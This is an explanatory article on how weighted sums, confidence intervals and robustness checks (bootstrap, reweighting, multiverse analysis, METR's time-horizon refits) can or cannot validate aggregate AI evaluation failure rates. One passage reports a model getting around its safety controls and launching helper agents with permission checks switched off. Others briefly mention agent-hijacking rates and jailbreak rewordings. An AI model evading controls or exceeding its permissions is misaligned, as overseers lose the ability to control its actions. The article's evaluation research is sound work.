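# Whether sensitivity analysis can validate aggregate AI evaluation results that assume uniform failure rates

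## How an evaluation turns many results into one number

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. The evaluator gives the system a set of prompts or tasks, a person or program grades each response, and the evaluator summarises the grades, often as a single figure such as a failure rate (the fraction of cases in which the system did something it should not have done). An aggregate result is one figure that summarises many kinds of prompts, tasks or settings. Developers routinely publish such figures. For example, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied a model release in August 2025, gives the model's rate of harmless responses to rule-breaking requests as 98.76%, give or take 0.29 points, across a wide range of policy topics.

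An aggregate figure depends on the test data and on assumptions, some of which nobody can check from the data. A common assumption is that failures are about equally frequent across kinds of use, including untested ones. When researchers doubt an assumption, they often use sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the analysis under other assumptions or choices to see how much the result changes. Whether this can validate an aggregate result depends on how the assumption of equal rates entered the calculation.

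### Strata, shares and a weighted sum

A stratum is a group of cases that may have its own failure rate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026), a statistical paper on comparing systems while results are still coming in, lists task, prompt family, language, difficulty, safety category and deployment context as ways to divide AI cases into strata. The deployment mixture is the share of real use that falls in each stratum. An evaluator might get it from deployment logs or a policy, or choose it. Hait insists on separating this mixture from the share of test data collected in each stratum, because the deployment mixture defines the quantity the evaluator wants to know.

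Write w for a stratum's share of real use and r for its failure rate. With K strata, the overall failure rate R is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

If 90% of use is coding questions with a 1% failure rate and 10% is medical questions with a 5% failure rate, the overall failure rate is 0.9% + 0.5% = 1.4%. This weighted sum is exact for any division into strata, as long as each case belongs to exactly one.

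The plain average of a test uses the same formula, with the test's own shares (call them v) in place of w. *Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how evaluators test the search systems that feed documents to language models, subtracts one sum from the other to get the expected error of the plain average, which is the sum of (v − w) × r over all strata. If the test's shares match deployment, every term is zero. The error is also zero if all the failure rates are equal, because both sets of shares add up to one and the differences cancel. The homogeneity assumption is that rates are equal across all strata, including untested ones. Anyone who reports a plain average from a test whose shares don't match deployment is relying on that assumption, or on the errors happening to cancel.

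A stratum with no test cases has v = 0, so its failure rate drops out of the average. Klearman and colleagues call the resulting bias irreducible because a larger test of the same kind does not reduce it. They found nearly the same problem in NFCorpus, a medical search benchmark. Of the 326 topic clusters into which they sorted its documents, 26 held 17.3% of the documents but received only 1.1% of the test queries. One cluster, on immune cells, had 122 documents and a single query. Search quality tended to be worse in the under-tested clusters, so the average overstated the systems' quality. One weakness of this comparison is that a topic's share of the documents need not match its share of user queries. Klearman and colleagues accept that the real mix of queries is often unknown, so they prefer to report results stratum by stratum.

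### An example with three contexts

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that people will use in three contexts, A, B and C. It will go ahead only if the failure rate in deployment is below 2%. The evaluator runs 1,000 prompts.

| Context | Share of real use | Test prompts | Share of test | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 800 | 80% | 8 | 1% |
| B | 15% | 200 | 20% | 2 | 1% |
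| C | 5% | 0 | 0% | none possible | unknown |

The evaluator reports 10 failures in 1,000, a rate of 1%. Now put the observed rates into the weighted sum. A contributes 0.80 × 1%, B contributes 0.15 × 1%, and together they make 0.95%. The remaining term is 0.05 times the failure rate in C, for which there is no data at all. The reported 1% is the deployment rate only if C also fails 1% of the time. (The range of results that C allows is a question of bounds, the lowest and highest values compatible with the data.)

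### Where equal rates enter the number

Pooling the tested strata is the most visible place where the evaluation assumes a uniform failure rate. Pooling does no harm in the table, because A and B have the same observed rate. But if 2 of the ten failures had been in A and 8 in B, the pooled rate would still be 1%, while users in context B would face a 4% failure rate, double the company's limit. Something similar happened with a real model. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of violating requests, against 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Almost the whole gap came from one category, illegal and controlled substances, where the new model failed more than 25% of the time and the old one less than 5%. The total is a weighted sum, so if a difference of at least 20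 points in one category moved it by only 1.4 points, that category made up at most about 7% of the test.

That category was also new to the evaluation. Under the previous list of categories, the two models would have looked nearly alike, which shows how the assumption works for strata that the test leaves out. It enters, usually unstated, when someone applies the number to a use that the test did not include. Anthropic ran the Opus 4.1 assessment in English only, so applying the 98.76% to Turkish or Hindi conversations means assuming that language makes no difference. That can be roughly true, and the summary of the Mythos Preview results describes only minimal differences across seven tested languages. In other cases the setting matters a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing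 text that a product puts in front of each conversation) improved the model's handling of harmful requests on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A business that builds on the same model without those instructions is using it in a different stratum.

An evaluator who compares or pools a grader's failure counts without correcting them also assumes that the grader errs equally often in every stratum. There is reason to doubt this, since *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites toxicity labels that vary with the dialect of the text and the habits of the annotators.

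The last place where an evaluator assumes a uniform failure rate is inside a single stratum. To treat 800 prompts from context A as 800 separate pieces of evidence, the evaluator has to assume that each prompt is equally likely to produce a failure and that one failure does not make another more likely. Real failures may cluster, for instance around one phrasing. *New Report*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. On the table problems, scores varied more between questions than between repeated attempts at the same question. On the logic problems, they varied more between attempts. Someone who keeps asking one hard table question will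 therefore get a correct answer much less than 83% of the time.

### What a confidence interval covers

Evaluators usually attach a confidence interval to a rate, to show how much the figure might have differed with another random draw of prompts. For proportions, NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the agency's statistics handbook, recommends a method due to the statistician Edwin Wilson. With an observed rate p from n cases, the two limits are

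[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 failures in 1,000, the top line comes to 0.0119 ± 0.0065 and the divisor to 1.0038, so the interval runs from 0.54% to 1.83%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), can give impossible values when failures are rare. For context B alone, with 2 failures in 200, its lower limit is about −0.4%.

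The upper limit of 1.83% is below the company's 2% threshold, but that alone doesn't establish that the true failure rate is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers repeatedly computed 95% intervals this way, 95% of them would contain the true value, provided that every assumption behind the calculation were correct. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that such misreadings remain common even among people with advanced statistical training.

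The 95% interval in the example, from 0.54% to 1.83%, assumes that the 1,000 prompts are correctly graded, independent draws from the population that the rate is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST publication behind the announcement, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of questions like them. Here, the interval describes a population of prompts like those in the test, 80% from A and 20% from B. It does not account for context C or for grading errors. If the evaluator ran ten times as many prompts in the same proportions and saw 100 failures in 10,000, the interval would narrow to between 0.82% and 1.21%, but the test would still include no prompts from C.

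Klearman and colleagues add that when a test leaves out strata with unusually high or low rates, it also leaves out part of the real variation, so the interval is too narrow.

### Sensitivity analysis, tests and validation

FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, describes sensitivity analysis as a series of analyses that explore how robust a conclusion is to departures from the main analysis's assumptions and to limitations in the data. For example, if the main analysis of a trial assumes that patients who dropped out fared like those who stayed, the sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with a different assumption. All the analyses have to estimate the same quantity, and the FDA prefers researchers to state which assumption they are changing instead of just comparing several methods. The guidance also mentions tipping-point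 analysis, which looks for how badly an assumption must fail before the conclusion changes. It warns that where sensitivity analysis cannot fully explore the effect of wrong assumptions, the main analysis may not be acceptable as a basis for decisions.

A statistical test instead measures how unusual the data would be if a whole set of assumptions were true. Greenland and colleagues stress that an unremarkable result does not show that the hypothesis is correct, because the same data would be unremarkable under many other hypotheses. The FDA guidance places tests and confidence intervals within the main analysis, whose robustness a sensitivity analysis then examines.

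Validation against an outcome needs new evidence. The company could release the assistant, measure how often it fails across all three contexts, and compare that rate with the predicted 1%. A sensitivity analysis uses only the 1,000 original results, and it can only calculate what the overall failure rate would be if the rate in C took a given value. Outcome data can also be incomplete. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of hiring, where an employer mostly sees the job performance of the people it hired. A model that predicts well for them may not predict well for the applicants the employer turned away.

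### Three meanings of "untestable"

People call an assumption untestable in at least three different situations, and the remedies have little in common.

Sometimes an evaluation has too few cases. Context B has 2 failures in 200 prompts, and the Wilson interval for B alone runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, so these data can't show whether B's failure rate is below 2%. More prompts from B would settle that. Statisticians call B's failure rate identified because unlimited data of the same kind would determine it.

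In other cases the results exist but nobody recorded the stratum. Suppose the evaluator kept all 1,000 grades but lost the column showing which context each prompt came from. The ten failures could then be 8 in A and 2 in B, or all ten could be in B, which would mean failure rates of 0% in A and 5% in B. Collecting more unlabelled results would make the overall failure rate more precise but wouldn't show how the failures are split. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that when two accounts agree about everything observable and differ only about something hidden, no amount of the same observations can show which is right. Avoiding the problem takes little effort if the evaluator logs the context from the start. The FDA similarly suggests planning in advance to record why data are missing from trials.

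Context C is a harder problem because the evaluator has no access to the setting. C might be a customer's private network, or a use that will not exist until after release. Better labels or more results from A and B would not help. Published figures often have this limit. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 got around its safety controls, or launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, all from its own internal use of the model. For customers' systems that Anthropic does not monitor, the figure is a guess by analogy. Mukundan and colleagues see two ways to address this problem: new evidence from outside the existing data, or a restriction that someone can justify on substantive grounds. If neither is available and the evidence leaves a range of possible values, they recommend checking whether the planned action is justified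 across the whole range.

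## What robustness checks vary and what they leave fixed

The sensitivity analysis that the FDA describes starts from an assumption and changes it. Researchers often start instead from a set of standard checks and take a number to be sound if it barely moves. Lu and White (2014), in *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics*, describe this habit in economics, where researchers add or remove regression variables and treat a stable coefficient as a sign that the model has the right structure. They show that the usual checks are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of that.

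The company's assistant shows how the habit can go wrong. Suppose that context C, which nobody tested, has a failure rate of 30%. The deployment failure rate is then 0.95% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%, so under its own 2% rule the company should not release the assistant. The evaluator, who doesn't know this, has 10 failures in 1,000 prompts, all from contexts A and B, and tries six common checks.

| Check | What changes | What stays fixed | Error it can reveal |
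|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling (the bootstrap) | Which recorded results enter the calculation, at random | The pool of prompts, strata and grades | A rate based on too few cases |
| Reweighting strata | Each stratum's share of the total | Each tested stratum's observed rate | A test mixture unlike the deployment mixture |
| Leaving one stratum out | The list of strata | The rates in the remaining strata | One stratum that drives the result |
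| Dropping influential results | A few results, picked to move the conclusion most | All the other results | A conclusion that depends on a handful of cases |
| Paraphrasing prompts | The wording | The task and its context | A result that depends on the wording |
| Multiverse analysis | Choices in processing and analysing the data | The raw data | A result that depends on an arbitrary choice |

### Resampling

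In a bootstrap, the evaluator draws 1,000 results at random, with replacement, from the 1,000 on record, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the failure rate and repeat the process thousands of times. In the example, the resampled rates average 1%, and the middle 95% of them lie between about 0.4% and 1.7%, a range that serves as a confidence interval. No resample contains a prompt from C, because the original results include none.

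The answer also depends on what the evaluator resamples. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions about social stereotypes and resampled groups of related questions instead of single ones, so 1,000 questions counted as 250 units. If the ten failures in the example all came from two families of near-identical prompts, resampling prompts one by one would make the 1% failure rate look more certain than it is. Resampling whole families would reveal the extra uncertainty.

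El Kady and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a cheaper evaluation leads to the same conclusions as the full one. One way they cut costs was to use fewer questions, reducing each benchmark to as little as about an eighth of its size. At half size and at the smallest size, they made five different selections of questions to see how much the selection mattered. On questions about images, Qwen3-VL scored 92.2% on the full test and averaged 92.7% on the half-size tests and 91.8% on the smallest ones. These averages are close to the full score, but the standard deviation across the five selections was 0.8 points at half size and 2.9 points at the smallest, so an evaluator who made only one small selection could easily have been several points off. The spread was larger at the smallest size in all 18 of their comparisons. Because the selections overlap, these standard deviations only describe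 the spread and are not proper error estimates.

### Reweighting the strata

To reweight, the evaluator replaces each context's share of the test with another share, usually its share of real use. A and B make up 80% and 15% of real use, so they make up 84.2% and 15.8% of use within the tested contexts. The reweighted failure rate is still 1%.

The check is more useful where strata differ. El Kady and colleagues also compressed their models, storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16. This lowered accuracy on BBQ, a text benchmark, by 4.45 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 7.05 for Gemma-4-12B. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't give enough information to tell which person the question is about, and the other half include that information. Qwen2.5-VL lost 9.10 points on the ambiguous questions and gained 0.20 on the unambiguous ones. Gemma lost 14.40 points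 on the unambiguous questions and gained 0.30 on the ambiguous ones.

Compression therefore seems to hurt Gemma more, but only because half of the benchmark's questions are ambiguous. In a product where 90% of the questions are ambiguous, the same figures give a loss of about 8.2 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.2 for Gemma. The averages did fall, so someone looking only at them would have known there was a problem, but not where. Processing more questions at once, by contrast, moved accuracy by at most 0.35 points and caused only small changes within the benchmark's categories, so the average and the category results agreed.

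Reweighting has a strict limit, which takes two lines to prove. Call the observed rates in the tested strata r₁ to r_T, the lowest of them m and the highest M. Let the new weights u₁ to u_T be any numbers that are zero or more and add up to one. Every rate satisfies m ≤ r ≤ M. Multiply this by each stratum's weight and add up over the strata:

m = Σ u m ≤ Σ u r ≤ Σ u M = M

The reweighted rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates observed. For Gemma, the change must fall between −14.40 and +0.30 points, whatever the weights. In the company's example, the lowest and highest rates are both 1%, so reweighting can only produce 1%.

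This sum doesn't include C's failure rate, so the evaluator computes the same number whether C fails 0%, 30% or 100% of the time. The real deployment rate does depend on C's failure rate, and at 2.45% it is well above both observed rates. Giving C its proper weight of 5% doesn't help, because the evaluator would still need the missing failure rate.

Leaving one stratum out is a special case of reweighting, with one weight set to zero and the others scaled up, so the same proof applies. In the example, leaving out A gives 2 failures in 200 and leaving out B gives 8 in 800, both 1%. If 2 of the ten failures had been in A and 8 in B, leaving out A would have given 4% and leaving out B 0.25%, which would have exposed the difference. An evaluator can also predict the rate in B from A and see how far off the prediction is. This gives some evidence about how well rates carry over between contexts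 such as A and B, but not about whether C resembles them.

### Dropping the most influential results

The bootstrap omits results at random. A harsher check is to look for the few results whose removal would change the conclusion. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, did this for Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, gets answers from two language models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score θ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

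1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Trying every small set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes that contribute most, and recomputed the scores exactly.

Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues asked a strong language model to look at both votes, and it described them as atypical of what users prefer.

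Other rankings were harder to change. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The careful design may explain part of the difference, but so may a larger gap between the leading models, since models with close scores swap places more easily. Huang and colleagues found the same fragility in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. It is sensible to conclude that the data could not separate the two versions of GPT-4, even though a ranking has to put one of them first.

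Random resampling can miss a ranking's dependence on a small fraction of the votes. The site also publishes a ranking based on bootstrap confidence intervals, and Huang and colleagues found cases where its single leader no longer held first place alone after they removed so few votes.

In the company's example, the conclusion is that the failure rate is below 2%. Removing two failures lowers the rate to 0.8%, and removing two passes leaves it at 1.0%. Only removing passes can raise the rate, and the evaluator would have to remove more than 500, over half the test, to get it above 2%. Removing about 85 passes would push the top of the confidence interval above 2%. The company's conclusion is extremely robust by this standard, even though it is wrong.

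### Rewording the prompts

A model may respond to a prompt's wording instead of its meaning. The evaluator can test this by rewriting each prompt several ways and running the test again. Suppose three rewritten versions produce 9, 11 and 12 failures in 1,000, so the rate stays near 1%. Unlike the earlier checks, this one collects new data, but the data still come from contexts A and B.

The wording of prompts can greatly affect evaluation results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates a model that has learned to refuse particular phrasings from one that avoids the harm however someone asks for it. The two look the same on a fixed set of prompts. Published attacks that move a request into the past tense, another language or a role-play suggest that models often refuse a request in one wording but comply with it in another. Kaur wants evaluators to report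 a model's consistency across such variants alongside its ordinary score.

Even if such changes leave the average about the same, they may alter individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested this with a related change, putting irrelevant text before each question without altering the question itself. They used ten versions of the text, each made up of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of made-up words. Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each version.

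For every question, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the share of correct answers without the text from the share with it. Averaging these differences gives the usual change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. Averaging their absolute values gives what they call instability. If half of the questions gain 10 points and half lose 10, accuracy doesn't change and instability is 10 points. They also computed the average loss among the tenth of questions that lost the most. With twenty answers per question, random variation would make both measures look large even if the text had no effect. So they estimated this inflation by bootstrapping the answers given without the text, and subtracted it.

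OpenAI's gpt-4.1 scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the irrelevant text changed its accuracy by 0.0 points. Instability was 4.3 points, and accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 3.0 points overall and by 53.2 points on the worst-hit tenth.

An evaluator would have had little basis for predicting which questions would suffer. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro. Performance was no more likely to change on ambiguous questions than on others. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its performance would change, but not whether it would improve or worsen.

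Zhang and colleagues mostly ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When they had gpt-4.1 reason step by step, the loss in the worst-hit tenth fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. Accuracy also wasn't always stable, since one small Gemini model gained 8.5 points on GPQA. But an evaluator who checked only gpt-4.1's average would have reported that the model ignores irrelevant text.

### Running many defensible analyses

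An evaluator makes many choices in turning raw data into a final number, such as how to handle duplicate prompts and unclear responses, and which weights to use. In a multiverse analysis, the evaluator repeats the analysis for every reasonable combination of these choices and looks at all the results together. A specification curve is a chart of these results, sorted by size, with the choices behind each one shown underneath.

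Steegen et al. (2016), who introduced the method, applied it to a published finding that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. In the first study, the original analysis gave p = 0.012, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The researchers had made five debatable choices in preparing the data, such as which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" is single. Steegen et al. listed the reasonable alternatives, mostly from papers by the same research group, and found that only 7 of the 120 consistent combinations gave a significant result.

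Results that agree are harder to interpret. Steegen et al. say that the method does not measure the strength of the evidence for an effect. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to chart multiverse results, describes a dispute over whether to focus on the estimates or on the specifications that produce them, and reports that scholars tend to favour the specifications. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, explains that a result found in most of the analyses is not more likely to be correct for that reason, because the analyses are not a random sample. Analyses that share influential choices can also produce nearly identical datasets, which creates a false impression of robustness.

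A longer list of checks doesn't solve the problem either. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes having a language model write the analyses while playing researchers with opposite prior beliefs, as well as a neutral one. This can produce analyses that a single analyst might not think of, and the researchers with opposite beliefs made systematically different choices, but all the simulated researchers used the same dataset.

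For AI evaluations, a more basic problem is that the records often don't exist. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, examined Inspect Evals, a large public collection of AI evaluations built for a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. They tried to reconstruct a past claim from the recorded evidence for each of the 124 eligible evaluations in one fixed version of the collection, but had to stop for 110 of them. Some lacked the results needed to compare systems, and others lacked the AI judge's grading decisions. Rerunning the evaluations would not have helped, since new results can't show what supported the old claims.

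That left 14 evaluations that Qin and Tong could analyse. One was AgentDojo, which measures how often attackers succeed in hijacking an AI agent. Several documented methods turn its outcomes into a rate, and they differ in which runs they count and how they average them. Qin and Tong accepted two of these methods for their main analysis and kept three disputed ones for a wider comparison. Under the published method, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time against Claude 3.5, 20.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. One of the disputed methods gave 1.3%, 32.0% and 19.7%, which reverses the order of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. Claude had the lowest rate under all five methods, so for these outcomes the claim that Claude is the hardest of the three to hijack is robust, but the full ranking is not.

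In Qin and Tong's analysis of BEIR, a benchmark for search systems, the winner and two of the three comparisons between pairs of systems stayed the same across five ways of scoring the results. Across 25 ways, the winner varied and none of the three comparisons held throughout. They describe the longer list as exploratory, and some of its methods may not belong there. Still, a finding of robustness applies only to the set of analyses someone chose.

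Suppose the evaluator of the company's assistant has four choices with two options each: whether to merge duplicates, how to count unclear responses, whether to exclude runs that timed out, and which weights to use. Suppose also that all 16 resulting analyses give failure rates between 0.8% and 1.2%. METR, a research organisation, does something similar on a smaller scale when it fits alternative statistical models to its estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete. The evaluator could also replace the grader, though graders can err more in some groups than in others. All 16 analyses use the same 1,000 prompts, none of them from C.

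### Why agreement between the checks is no evidence about C

The evaluator now has six checks that all give about 1%, but this does not make an overall rate of 1% more likely. The 1,000 results came only from A and B, so they are exactly as probable if C fails 30% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time. Each check is a calculation on those results or on new results from A and B, so the same is true of its outcome, and would be true of any further checks of this kind.

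Kaur makes this point more generally with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. There is a limit to how far a test's results can shift beliefs about a model's safety, and rescoring or aggregating those results cannot raise it.

If contexts tend to resemble each other, low failure rates in A and B make a low rate in C more likely. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the evaluator has to justify it with something other than the six checks, which cover only A and B. If it is justified, the original 10 failures in 1,000 already support a low rate in C.

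A result can pass every robustness check and still be very wrong. Kaur shows this with a counterexample for the best possible outcome, a test with no failures. Let Q be the distribution of prompts in the test and P the distribution in deployment. A clean test on 520 prompts from Q lets the evaluator state, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate under Q is below 0.57%. Suppose the model causes harm on every prompt in some region H and nowhere else, and that H makes up 0.01% of Q and 99% of P. The probability that all 520 test prompts miss H is 0.9999^520, or about 95%. So the test will very probably come back clean, even though the model will cause harm on 99% of deployment prompts.

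H's share of the test can be arbitrarily close to zero while its share of deployment is arbitrarily close to one. A clean test therefore puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the evaluator adds a linking assumption, which states how failure rates in the test relate to failure rates in deployment. For example, the evaluator might assume that no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test. The harm rate in deployment could then be at most ten times the rate in the test, or 5.7%. The company can't assume this, or any larger multiple, because C makes up 5% of real use and none of the test.

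Kaur's example shows that the test data alone cannot rule out such a model, though nobody suggests that real models behave this way. It also shows that any limit on deployment harm comes partly from the linking assumption. Kaur still argues that a clean test can be strong evidence about the distribution it samples when the harm is fairly common.

### What a failed check establishes

A robustness check that fails is much more informative than one that passes. The claim that a conclusion doesn't depend on a few cases, or on an arbitrary choice, covers every small set of cases or every reasonable choice, so one exception refutes it. The method of Huang and colleagues has this asymmetry. When they report that removing a set of votes changes a ranking, they have recomputed the ranking and confirmed the change. But their search is approximate, so such a set may still exist when the search finds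 nothing.

An average can fail a robustness check and still be right. Suppose again that A had 2 of the ten failures and B had 8, and that the company's users came only from A and B, in the same 80:20 proportion as the test. Leaving out B would move the rate from 1% to 0.25%, yet 1% would be a fair estimate for those users. This fits Lu and White's finding that passing such checks isn't necessary for validity. The check has still exposed a real difference between the contexts, which the company should want to know about.

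A failed check can also show what to fix. In the fertility research, much of the disagreement between analyses came from one survey question, which offered "dating or involved with only one partner" as a single answer. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer question would have cut the 120 combinations for the first study to 40. Huang and colleagues could read the two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena, and recommend that such sites ask voters how confident they are and filter out prompts that don't help distinguish models. El Kady and colleagues could advise anyone planning to compress Gemma to test it on questions where the text contains the answer.

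## METR's published checks on its time-horizon estimates

Qin and Tong could not recheck most of the evaluations they examined because nobody had kept the necessary records. METR, by contrast, publishes the data and code behind its best-known figure, the time horizon. In March 2026 it also published a long analysis by Alexander Barry of how much that figure changes under other modelling choices.

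*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than the person would. In March 2026 the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

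### From 228 tasks to one number

The test had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to do it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where no usable times exist, an expert estimates the length instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of the method, reports that this applies to 29% of the tasks. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

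METR then fits a curve that links a task's length to the model's chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The same formula can be written as

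log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of a task's length lowers it by the same amount, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and a sixteenth when β = 0.5. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, which puts β at roughly 0.6.

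To find h and β, METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood, meaning that it picks the values that make the recorded results most probable:

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeeded, and the weight w is 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the task's family. With these weights, a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times as much.

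METR computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from the shape of the fitted curve and not from any result on tasks that long. David Rein of METR has stressed how noisy the figure is.

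### Where the method assumes uniformity

The formula uses only a task's length in human time, so it gives the same success rate to a machine-learning task and a cybersecurity task if each takes people an hour. METR's data contradict this assumption that success rates are uniform at each length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each of those tasks had a 50% success rate, all eight attempts would have had the same outcome on fewer than 1% of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. Repeated attempts by one model at one task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% implied by the fitted curves.

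The curve can still be right as an average over tasks of a given length, but that average depends on the mix of tasks at that length, just as a pooled failure rate depends on the mix of prompts.

The formula also assumes that the log-odds of success fall at a steady rate across all task lengths. Using the horizon to describe AI's abilities in general assumes that the tasks in the suite represent those outside it.

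### How far the estimate for Opus 4.6 moves

The March analysis focuses on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the limit of what the task suite could measure. A weaker model fails many of the long tasks, and those failures constrain the upper part of its curve. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so its estimate depended more on the assumptions.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
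|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8h 20m | about 1h 35m |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9h | over 2h |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 50m |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7h 38m | 1h 16m |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5h 20m | 1h 1m |

(Most of the figures marked "about" are worked back from percentage changes that METR reports.)

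In the third row, the 50% horizon falls by three hours even though turning failures into successes makes the model strictly better. This happens because the likelihood heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 0.7 where it predicts 50%. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, so the fitted curve avoids predictions as high as 99.9%. With only two parameters, it does this by flattening everywhere, which also makes it fall more slowly on long tasks.

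A rough reconstruction from the published numbers gives a slope of about 0.6 for the real data and about 0.9 for the altered data. The two curves cross at five or six hours, where both put the success rate near 60%. The steeper curve, from the altered data, then falls to 50% at 9 hours instead of 12. The results on long tasks are the same in both datasets, so failures on tasks of a few minutes were adding three hours to an estimate about half-day tasks, because the formula fits short and long tasks with a single slope.

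METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One capped the success rate at 99.5%, so that a rare failure on an easy task would matter less. Another used a curve with much thicker tails, and others minimised squared error, which is less sensitive to confident wrong predictions. Four smoothed the recorded success rates instead of fitting a formula. Among the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied about 1.5-fold and the 80% horizon about 2-fold, and other models mostly moved less. In this small multiverse analysis, most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raised the 80% horizon, in some cases doubling it.

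METR's code also mistakenly penalised steep slopes until early March 2026, and removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The bootstrap could not have revealed this error because every resample used the same penalised fit.

### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, deliberately or not. METR therefore refitted the horizons on the private tasks alone. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, some up and some down. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

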